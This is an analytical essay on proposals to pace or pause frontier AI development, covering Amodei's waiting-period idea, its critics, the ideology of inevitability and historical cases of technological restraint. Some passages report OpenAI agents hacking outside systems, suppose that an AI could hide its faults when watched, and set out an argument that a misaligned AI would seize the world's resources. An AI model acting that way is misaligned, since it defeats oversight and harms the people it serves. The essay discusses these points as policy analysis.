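Lifland (2026) quotes more of Amodei's proposal in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Amodei wants governments to be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. Anthropic had asked in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a power to block or deter dangerous deployments, and the new proposal would also let governments act before a company had a product to sell.

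The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, as an experiment, for each new model that advances the frontier.

A wait like this delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers can go on using the previous model. Suppose that the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one. A wait of *w* days then costs

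*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

days of progress. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the 14-day wait costs 7 days. If it makes research only 10% faster, the wait costs little more than a day, and if it makes research ten times as fast, almost 13 days. The rule therefore slows progress most when self-improvement is fastest, which is when Amodei most wants a brake.

In a much more detailed model by Lifland's group, a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are central estimates, and the ranges around them are wide. For the longer wait, the group generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small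 improvement. A company under competitive pressure might decide that many improvements are too small to count.

### Where pacing becomes a pause

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, calls this a pause, but it applied only to pretraining. Research continued, and a pause in the development of more capable AI would have stopped that too.

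This makes a large difference to how much time the delay gains. Lifland's group estimates that it pushed back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because six weeks can be a large share of one company's lead and still hardly affect when somebody builds a dangerous system. (One reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety, which may matter more.)

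Some forms of pacing could turn into a true pause. Lifland reports that Amodei prefers blocking models above certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match, rather than capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. Companies would hardly notice such a rule if the necessary safety work took three months, but if it took three years, the rule would amount to a three-year pause at that level. An agency that lengthened the waiting period enough could have a similar effect on self-improvement.

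### "Infeasible and undesirable"

Amodei nevertheless writes in Part 2 that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely.

The danger from authoritarian states is a reason against democracies stopping alone, but not against a pause that China joins. A temporary pause would only postpone the benefits of AI. A slowdown postpones them too, so anyone who supports one has already accepted that some cures will arrive later.

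Even if people can build AI safely, they may not know how to yet. If researchers need five more years to learn, companies should wait five years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good work and moderate caution will make the risks small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but the dispute is about much more capable ones.

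Only the point about rivals bears on whether a pause is feasible, and it shows that a pause is hard to arrange, not that it is impossible. Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, so he must think at least one company can stop. Anthropic's June statement is also hard to reconcile with Part 2, because giving the world an option to pause makes little sense if the world could not use it and should not want it.

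The new position keeps part of the old inevitability claim. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's original reason for building a technology it considers dangerous, which was that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better for safety-focused laboratories to be at the frontier. Amodei still expects many groups to be able to build powerful AI. But he now writes that the size of the risk depends on human choices, including choices about speed, which contradicts what he said in January about slowing down.

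The changes he cites, faster progress and a frightening accident, make a slowdown more desirable without making it easier. Faster progress may even make it harder by raising the value of winning. The better explanation is that competitors turned out to be more willing to slow down than he had assumed. In the race between companies, as in the race game between countries, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

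### Who agreed, and to what

The three leaders who endorsed the September essay did not promise the same things. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman went furthest by promising that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, as quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). According to ABC News, he welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting. His promise was to allow inspection, which shows outsiders how fast a company is moving but does not slow it down.

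The White House chose self-regulation on 29 September, when President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the name Trump wants the government to adopt for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. The accord states that laws may eventually make sense, but it creates no legal requirements, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company can develop AI.

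Trump called his AI "constitution" "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as the companies accepting responsibility. Self-regulation depends on executives listening to internal safety warnings, but on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

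Cooperation with China has gone less far. Berkowitz made the sweeping claim in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. In Part 2, Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down broader cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. A hotline could stop an accident from becoming a crisis between governments, but it would not slow AI development in either country.

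Executives who admit the danger may also strengthen the case for the halt they oppose. By September, legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, by Basu's account, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". People who read the valuation alongside the warning may well conclude that someone should stop the company. But saying nothing would be riskier, because the public would be even angrier to learn after an accident that the executives had known.

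### Regulatory capture and who decides

Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable, since established companies can usually afford compliance more easily than new ones. But he also warned that a slowdown would let China catch up, so by his own reasoning the companies would have harmed America if they had accepted the dare.

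Anthropic has since accepted part of it by agreeing to the evaluators, the 14-day wait and the delayed training. Part 2 also proposes less legal protection than a company seeking regulatory capture would normally want. Amodei thinks that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying a federal AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A waiting period would also hold back the leading company the most, because its unused model would be the strongest.

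In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes the charge more carefully. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since he did not delay Anthropic's public offering. Altman, by contrast, postponed OpenAI's. Karpf also objects that Amodei wants the government to require the kind of testing Anthropic already does, arguing that an industry should not design its own regulation.

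The embedded evaluators are Karpf's main example. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by the government and the threat of heavy fines. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. If AI companies' funders paid them as much as the company's staff, the evaluators would have a reason to go easy on the company. If they earned a fifth as much for similar work, they would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

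Part 2 addresses some of this by proposing a law that would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block models. The proposal would be stronger if the government also paid the evaluators, or if evaluators had to wait some years before working for a company they had inspected.

Mowshowitz questions Amodei's reasoning more than his incentives. Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei admits that staying near the front also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that careful work can make AI safe enough, because nothing else would justify this strategy. A convenient belief can still be true, but it deserves more scrutiny than an inconvenient one, especially from the person who holds it.

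### Too slow to slow down

Critics who want a pause think Amodei is offering far too little. After the September essay, Häggström compared AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises the comparison so that the driver proposes to slow only to 85. Even if there were six more generations of Anthropic's models between the start of runaway self-improvement and loss of control, and all progress stopped during the waits, six 14-day waits would gain only 84 days.

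Amodei's best reply is that developers can already learn a great deal from today's models about what can go wrong, so if they slow down, they will see more warnings in time to act on them. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents support his view, since they exposed a serious fault while the damage was still small. But an AI might hide its faults if it detected that researchers were watching, and then slowing down a little would not help much.

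Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He therefore wants companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness (SURA). Scott Alexander has argued against this approach, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended it. The principle is hard to dispute if stopping causes a delay. If competitors take over, most of the benefit has to come from raising awareness, and a leading company that gave up a fortune out of fear would certainly get attention. But it could do that only once, and would then have much less influence over how others built AI.

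The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would use up part of an American lead of 6 to 12 months before anyone knew whether China would agree. Lifland thinks the gamble is worth taking because learning to make superintelligence safe will probably require many years of slowdown, far more than the lead could provide. If Amodei is right that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, chip controls and a modest lead might provide most of that time, and the case for gambling the lead on a deal is much weaker.

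## The case that inevitability is an ideology

Supporters of pacing and supporters of a pause both assume that people can decide how fast AI advances. A loose group of critics, most of them scholars and essayists who study technology, argue that so many people came to think otherwise because the inevitability claim is useful to those who build and sell AI. They say it makes decisions by particular executives, investors and officials look like fate, so that nobody seems to blame for the results and anyone who refuses to go along seems irrational.

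Critics call the claim that AI is inevitable an ideology, by which they mean a set of ideas that makes an arrangement benefiting some people look like the natural order of things. The linguist Norman Fairclough calls this process "naturalization". Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, adds that an ideology is most powerful once people stop noticing that it is one. The claim can be ideological even if the executives who make it sincerely believe it, and even if it is true.

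### Mumford, Ellul and Weizenbaum

The critics draw on earlier writers, including Lewis Mumford, an American historian of technology and cities. *AI and the Myth of the Machine* (McGlynn, 2026) applies Mumford's ideas to AI. The "myth of the machine" is the belief that better technology and better lives are inherently connected, so people only have to keep upgrading their machines. McGlynn compares it to theodicy, the branch of theology that explains how evil can exist without being God's fault. Believers in the myth credit technology with its benefits but blame the harm on misuse or carelessness, so no harm ever counts against the technology itself.

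Mumford traced the myth back to long before the first factories, to places such as medieval monasteries, where monks lived by a strict daily timetable. He argued that a change in values came before the machines, because people could build an industrial system that kept accelerating only after they had come to see the world as something to use.

McGlynn's modern example is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who told a Washington conference in April 2025 that humanity had to pass through the "eye of the needle" to reach the "promised land of AI" without killing everyone. McGlynn thinks that people who fear AI and people who celebrate it mostly believe in the same promised land and disagree about the chances of reaching it. The religious language is suggestive, but people use it for many kinds of hope. The comparison with theodicy suits Andreessen better than Schmidt, who admits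 that the technology could kill everybody.

Jacques Ellul, a French critic of technological society, defined "technique" as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity, as quoted in a reader's comment on Rough Type's *Eliza's world*. The term covers office procedures and advertising as well as machines. Ellul is an awkward ally for people who reject inevitability, because he thought technique had largely escaped human control.

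In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because it relieves everyone who believes it of responsibility. L. M. Sacasas quotes the passage in *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, an issue of his newsletter, The Convivial Society. In 1966, Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was astonished when people credited it with empathy, as *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) recounts, and he became one of the fiercest critics of his own field.

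Weizenbaum also described a university official who defended an unpopular decision by asking what good a moral stand would have done. Weizenbaum replied that the good of a moral act is in the act itself.

The critics' strongest argument is that even if AI is inevitable, that doesn't excuse the people who build it. A thief who takes a wallet from a park bench can't excuse himself by saying that somebody else would soon have taken it. Anthropic's original argument for building AI, that it is "coming regardless", is more sophisticated than the thief's, since the company also claims that it will be more careful than whoever would replace it. Someone who judges actions only by their results could accept that, but the company would still have to show that it is more careful and that joining the race has not sped it up.

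### Manufactured inevitability

Sacasas has written about claims of inevitability since about 2010. In 2012 he named the habit of making them the "Borg Complex", after the *Star Trek* aliens who tell their victims that resistance is futile. Its symptoms include using "Luddite" as an insult, treating caution as nostalgia, and mentioning past fears about technology only to dismiss present ones.

His newer phrase, "manufactured inevitability", describes people who say AI is bound to spread and then use money and power to make sure it does. Ohio State University has required students to use AI, for example, and Purdue has made "AI competency" a graduation requirement. Companies also add AI to search engines and software that people already use, whether or not they asked for it. Once AI is everywhere, it is easy to believe that its spread was inevitable.

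One of Sacasas's readers compared this to John Stuart Mill's argument in *The Subjection of Women* that if women were worse than men at a job, competition would keep them out of it and no law would be needed. In the same way, if AI were obviously the best tool, students would use it without being told to. Paris (2026), in *People Have the Right to Refuse AI*, similarly asks why companies are pushing AI so hard if it is inevitable. But universities also make students learn statistics, which is useful even though many would otherwise avoid it. Requiring AI therefore doesn't show that it is useless, only that somebody decided to require it, which is enough for Sacasas's argument.

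Jodi Dean's *The inevitability fetish* separates three messages that people hear as one: you can't stop AI, you shouldn't stop it, and you should build and spread it as fast as you can. The first doesn't imply the other two. Nobody can prevent death forever, for example, but it doesn't follow that people should hasten it.

Dean also suspects that technological determinism hides a belief about human nature, that the powerful will always take whatever new power becomes available. On this reading, billionaires who call AI inevitable mean that they can build it and intend to. This view is closer to Dafoe's theory of competition than Dean might like. If the pursuit of power drives AI progress, people can stop it only by defeating or restraining some of the world's richest companies and strongest governments.

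A reader objected that developers already give away AI models that run on ordinary computers, and that one person built OpenClaw, an AI agent that became hugely popular in early 2026. This is a good argument against the idea that AI would disappear if investors lost interest, but a weaker one about frontier AI, which still needs enormous data centres.

Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) defends the English textile workers whose name became an insult. They were skilled craftsmen who broke machines because owners were using the machines to take control of their livelihoods, and the state sentenced some of them to death. The commentary urges journalists to stop describing AI as a race between companies or countries, since ordinary people never agreed to take part. It also calls for lawmakers to regulate both how companies develop AI and how employers and schools use it.

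Most of these examples concern whether people use AI, but the inevitability claim is about whether somebody will build more capable AI. Purdue, for example, could drop its requirement without delaying the next frontier model.

The best-known victories over AI include the 2023 Hollywood screenwriters' strike, which won a promise that studios would not replace writers with AI. Protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on them, and a community group in Chile campaigned against a data centre because of the water it would use. In *How to be 'anti-AI' in the 21st century* (2025), Bailey and Mansouri, two academics at the University of Birmingham, list ways to oppose AI, from regulation and lawsuits to switching it off. They call AI irredeemably harmful and only "seemingly inevitable", but they still think its unrestrained spread is the most likely outcome.

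Campaigns against data centres have the most direct effect on frontier AI, because developers need data centres to train large models. A national law could do more than local campaigns, which would have to succeed in a great many places because a company that can't build in one town can usually try another.

### Who benefits from the promise of AGI

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a large part of why AI seems inevitable. In *The AGI Mythology*, it calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because people can justify any expense or harm by promising a machine that will solve everything. Schmidt, for instance, has dismissed worries about the energy AI uses by saying that humans aren't organised to solve climate change, so AGI is the best hope. Earlier promoters of technical fixes had to explain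 how their technology would solve the problem, but promoters of AGI can say the machine will work that out.

AI Now also recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s, partly because it feared Japan would dominate AI. The programme failed by its own standards, which shows that a race can feel urgent and turn out not to matter. But the programme relied on adding computing power and data, an approach that failed then and later produced today's models. So the forecasters of the 1980s were wrong about when AI would arrive, but may have been right that it would.

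Computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres trace the goal of building AGI to seven overlapping movements, which they call by the acronym "TESCREAL". These include transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, they trace these movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the prejudices of eugenics persist in the movement to build AGI, and that companies invoke "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability.

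If AI companies have inherited prejudices, their systems may well treat people unfairly, and testers can look for that. But the origins of an idea don't show whether it is true or useful. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which scientists still have good reason to use.

The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on this history. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. Nobody can test every use of a machine that is meant to do anything, the way an engineer can test whether a bridge will carry 40 tonnes. Companies that followed this advice would have to give up the generality that makes current models so useful. A lawyer who now uses one model to translate a contract, check its sums and draft a reply would need three systems.

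More generally, the argument from interests can't show that a claim is false. An umbrella seller's profit is a reason to check his forecast of rain, but he may still be right. The argument can also discredit almost any position a company takes. AI Now says that companies profit from claiming that nobody can stop AI, while Sacks says that they would profit from slowing it down. Both could be correct without establishing whether governments can or should slow AI.

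### Reading the executives closely

Two studies look for the ideology in what the industry's leaders write. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000). Barkett's title refers to the "sociotechnical imaginary", a term that Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced for a shared picture of a desirable future, reached through technology, that institutions act on. They were studying governments, but Barkett applies the term to companies, which also shape people's ideas of the future but don't answer to voters.

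Barkett finds four moves in both essays. First, the authors distance themselves from hype and then make enormous promises. Amodei, for example, complains about AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts cures for most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Second, the authors present AI as the next stage of a long history. Third, they admit risks without changing their forecasts. Fourth, they make their companies seem necessary without mentioning competitors or investors.

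The charge of inevitability fits Altman's essay well. He describes history as moving from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages, then along a "path" to the Intelligence Age, which implies that the route existed before anyone chose to take it. He sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked", leaving out the people who chose and funded that approach.

The evidence from Amodei's essay is weaker. In the main passage Barkett quotes, Amodei writes that simple moral intuitions lead to democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". This is a hedged claim about politics, not a claim that somebody is bound to build powerful AI.

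Pérez-Urbina used more texts and tried to make the reading systematic. The study began with 19 leading executives and investors, found 32 suitable texts, and analysed 14 of them, two each by seven authors, published between 2017 and 2025. Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences for or against "techno-supremacy", an excessive trust in technology's ability to solve social problems. The labelled sentences in each text, counted per 1,000 words and weighted so that some count double, give a score *P* for the doctrine and a score *A* against it. Then

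adherence = *P* − *A*

balance = min(*P*, *A*)/(*P* + *A*)

A text with *P* = 10 and *A* = 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of 0.33, where 0 is completely one-sided and 0.5 is even.

Ten of the 14 texts combined a near-utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable source of progress. Thirteen mentioned risks, and all 13 followed them with a point in technology's favour, such as a technical fix. Andreessen's manifesto was the only one that admitted no risks. Weizenbaum had noticed much the same pattern in essays about computers in the early 1970s, which praised the machines, listed some dangers and then promised technical solutions. The authors differed widely, however, and some texts opposed the doctrine. Five of the seven authors became more favourable to it over time.

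The scoring makes these results harder to interpret. A sentence that calls technology the main source of progress gets the same label as one that calls it inevitable, so the first result doesn't show how many texts claimed inevitability. Refuting a concern also counts as evidence of the doctrine, even when the refutation is correct, so an executive who pointed out a real error in a critic's figures would look more ideological.

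The two studies also disagree about *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett reads it as presenting AI as historically inevitable. Pérez-Urbina classifies it as "benign techno-optimism", a type of writing that openly challenges the idea that technology inevitably drives progress. Both used critical discourse analysis, which examines how wording reflects and supports power. Two careful readers using similar methods reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same essay, so the conclusions depend a good deal on the reader.

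Close reading can show what an essay leaves out, such as the investors behind a discovery or any future in which AI develops more slowly. It can't show whether the author believes what he writes, whether readers are persuaded, or whether the forecast is wrong. Barkett acknowledges the lack of evidence about readers and says the point is not that Altman and Amodei are mistaken.

Barkett's boldest claim is that the position of these companies pushes their leaders towards this kind of writing, whatever their personalities. Amodei's later essays test that claim. In January 2026 he said that stopping AI was untenable, which is far better evidence for Barkett than anything in the 2024 essay. But by September, while leading the same company against the same competitors, he was asking the industry to slow down. The pressure on him may be real, but it evidently didn't prevent him from changing his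 mind.

### Oversold or too dangerous

People who reject inevitability fall into two camps that mostly dislike each other. One thinks the industry has oversold AI. The other thinks AI is so dangerous that governments must stop it.

Rehak belongs to the first camp. He wrote in 2025 that all existing AI systems were undoubtedly narrow tools, and that language models recombine their training text statistically without any understanding. AI Now cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Paris wrote as late as March 2026 that AI companies were selling a product that "barely works".

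This camp sees extinction warnings as a form of advertising because they make the product sound immensely powerful. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026) that the industry imposed the story of human extinction, and that journalists repeat it because they assume the people who make the technology know best. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) adds that imagined catastrophes with huge numbers of victims distract from immediate harms that are harder to count.

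There is some truth in this. OpenAI's founders spoke of AI's dangers when they launched it in 2015, and companies do gain from sounding powerful. But the explanation doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares well. They don't sell AI, and they want governments to shut down the whole industry, which a company promoting its product would not welcome.

The results of 2026 have also badly damaged the claim that AI is mostly hype. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with a proof found using AI. Even if AI only recombines old text, it can make discoveries that eluded mathematicians for generations, so that description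 is no longer much of a guide to what AI can't do.

The sceptics have a stronger case about ordinary work. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of the tasks it tried. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". AI can therefore be highly capable and still disappoint the businesses that buy it.

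Paris's advice to refuse AI depends on how well AI works, unlike Weizenbaum's argument about responsibility. People lose very little by refusing a product that barely works. If the product works well, a firm that refuses it may lose customers to one that uses it, and the people who want to refuse will need laws or unions to protect them.

### The case for a full stop

Yudkowsky and Soares reject inevitability for the opposite reason. Their argument for a worldwide halt has roughly four steps:

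1. Developers don't write an AI's goals into it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can reliably tell from the numbers what it is aiming at.
2. A system can perform well in training and still pursue something else once it has more options. Evolution, for example, favoured people who had children, but people went on to invent contraception.
3. For almost any goal, an AI much more capable than humans would do better by taking control of the world's resources, and humans would be in the way.
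4. Nobody could learn from the first such failure, because nobody would survive it.

They conclude that every country has to stop, under a treaty that would also put the world's advanced chips under supervision.

The case for stopping doesn't require their near-certainty, which critics often object to. If someone gives each of the four steps an 80% chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are right is 0.8⁴, or 41%. That is far from certain but still an intolerable risk. To lower that risk to 1%, the same person would have to give each step only about a 32% chance.

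The best answer is to dispute the fourth step. If AI systems show their faults while they are still too weak to do great damage, as OpenAI's agents did in July, developers can learn from failures. This is why Amodei thinks slowing down is enough. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the dangerous system will differ from all the earlier ones in the respect that matters, its ability to win. Developers can't safely test that in advance, so the disagreement is over how much they can infer from weaker systems.

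Elmore and De Simone, who lead the campaign group PauseAI US, present a pause as a form of progress. They point to the Boeing 737 MAX that lost a door in mid-air, a recent and very complex aircraft, and argue that people mostly want progress in aircraft to make them safer. They accuse accelerationists of putting all technologies in the same category and looking back only at the ones that turned out well. They compare an accelerationist to a Neanderthal chief who sees *Homo sapiens* arriving and tells his tribe not to worry.

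They want more than safe AI before development resumes. Their conditions might also include trustworthy national and global institutions, plans for mass unemployment, a broad consensus such as a worldwide referendum, and a cultural shift toward deeper thinking about the future. They worry that even an AI that served human interests could leave people a contented but domesticated species, with machines making every important decision.

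Such a pause could easily last as long as a halt, because nobody could say for sure when people had begun to think deeply enough. This partly supports the fear of an endless pause. Elmore and De Simone could answer that they are being honest about the size of the decision, and that a few companies should not make it for everyone. A campaign that wanted to reassure its opponents would still be wise to choose conditions that somebody can check.

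### Do the critics believe in fate too?

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that opponents of inevitability often write as if the future were fixed. They compared one text from each of three groups: *The Problem*, by Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); Andreessen's manifesto; and the research philosophy of DAIR, Gebru's institute. They asked what future each text describes, whose interests and values it puts first, what role it gives science, and how much of that future people can change.

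Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in the views of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. MIRI expects extinction unless the world builds an "off switch", a way to halt AI development everywhere. Andreessen expects abundance as long as governments leave markets alone. DAIR expects AI to deepen existing inequalities unless communities take power over research. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each presents its own remedy as the only escape from an otherwise settled future.

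The warning about remedies is fair. If MIRI is right about the danger, there may still be several ways to reduce it, and a reader who hears only about the off switch may not look for the others. But the charge of determinism goes too far. MIRI says what will happen *if* people build superintelligence, and it campaigns because it thinks they might not. Like nearly every warning, this one is conditional, and "If you drink this, you will die" doesn't imply that anyone will drink it. DAIR is even further from fatalism, since it insists that researchers can refuse to build harmful systems.

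Three texts are also too few to show how common such thinking is, and Oldenburg and Papyshev describe their study as a snapshot. They cite broader research by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all treated AI as inevitable and disruptive. If so, the belief isn't confined to people with shares in AI companies. Governments may have picked it up from the industry or have their own reasons for it, such as fear of one another.

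Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend that regulators take a pragmatic approach, judging AI by its observable results and adjusting the rules as they learn. This suits software that screens job applicants, because a regulator can find the bias, order a correction and compensate the people who lost out. The approach would work for superintelligence only if its early failures were small enough for people to survive, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

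## Have societies given up useful technologies?

We can use history to test the claim that AI progress cannot be stopped. If people have repeatedly turned down technologies that worked and that somebody wanted, then nothing about technology in general forces them to build AI, and those who believe AI is inevitable would have to explain what makes it different.

### What counts as restraint

*Technological restraint* is a decision not to develop or use a technology that is feasible and wanted by somebody. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for cases in which somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others. A company that drops a product because it would lose money does not count.

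People may never build a technology, may build it but barely use it, or may get it later than they could have. A delay alone doesn't show that anyone could prevent a technology permanently.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that societies often hold back from useful technologies. Her examples include fracking, gene drives and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), adds many cancelled weapons and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases and says many still need proper analysis.

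Some of these cases fail the test. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them, so nobody decided against sawmills. The United States planned to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit and launched needles in 1963, but lost interest because communications satellites worked better. Grace also points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. That was neglect rather than restraint, though it shows that people can be slow to start developing even an enormously beneficial technology.

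Technologies that people gave up are also less likely to be remembered than those they built. Most people have heard of the atomic bomb, but few know that the physicist Edward Teller wanted to build a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. If people built 100 technologies and gave up 50, and historians remembered 90% of those built but only 10% of those given up, historians would know of 90 and 5. They would conclude that people give up one technology in 19, when the truth is one in three. Maas adds that people who hear of an abandoned technology often assume it would never have worked.

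But people who compile lists of cases of restraint are looking for it, and may leave out failed attempts at it. So the 160 cases can show that restraint happens, but not how often.

### The biologists' moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some worried that bacteria carrying the combined DNA might spread disease. On 26 July 1974, the journal *Science* published a letter from the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asking scientists to put off certain experiments. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided to resume the work under strict guidelines.

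The moratorium lasted about seven months. It was fairly easy to keep because it covered only some experiments and a meeting was planned for the end. The scientists also had a selfish reason to act. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg as saying that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

Some objected even to modest precautions. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who argued at an earlier Asilomar meeting that safety measures would delay the control of cancer and that "it behooves us to accept some risk". Black was right that delay can do harm, and the danger turned out to be much smaller than many had feared. Biologists have since done millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health. But the pause did little harm and did not become a permanent ban. Human insulin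 made by bacteria was on sale by the early 1980s.

A pause is also useful only if developers don't make up the lost time immediately afterwards. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found just one technology that grew faster after an outside event interrupted it than it had before. This is weak evidence about AI, because chips could keep improving during a pause, but it suggests that technologies don't normally catch up quickly.

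### Cloned people and edited children

Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (The Guardian, 2025) that nobody had cloned a human by July 2025, although it had been technically possible for more than a decade. Many countries forbid human cloning, and a doctor who tried it elsewhere would risk professional disgrace.

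In 2015, a group of biologists, including veterans of Asilomar, called for similar restraint on heritable gene editing, which makes changes that later generations inherit. The restraint held until November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

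His experiment shows that one determined person can break a voluntary ban. But China punished him for work that had given it a lead, which counts against the idea that countries always seize an advantage. Grace considers human genetic engineering a notable example because countries avoid it without any formal agreement, even though it might make them more competitive.

The temptation may have been weak, however. Parents who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested instead, and cloning offers most parents nothing they want. A government hoping for cleverer citizens would have to wait at least 20 years for them to grow up.

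### Power stations and airliners

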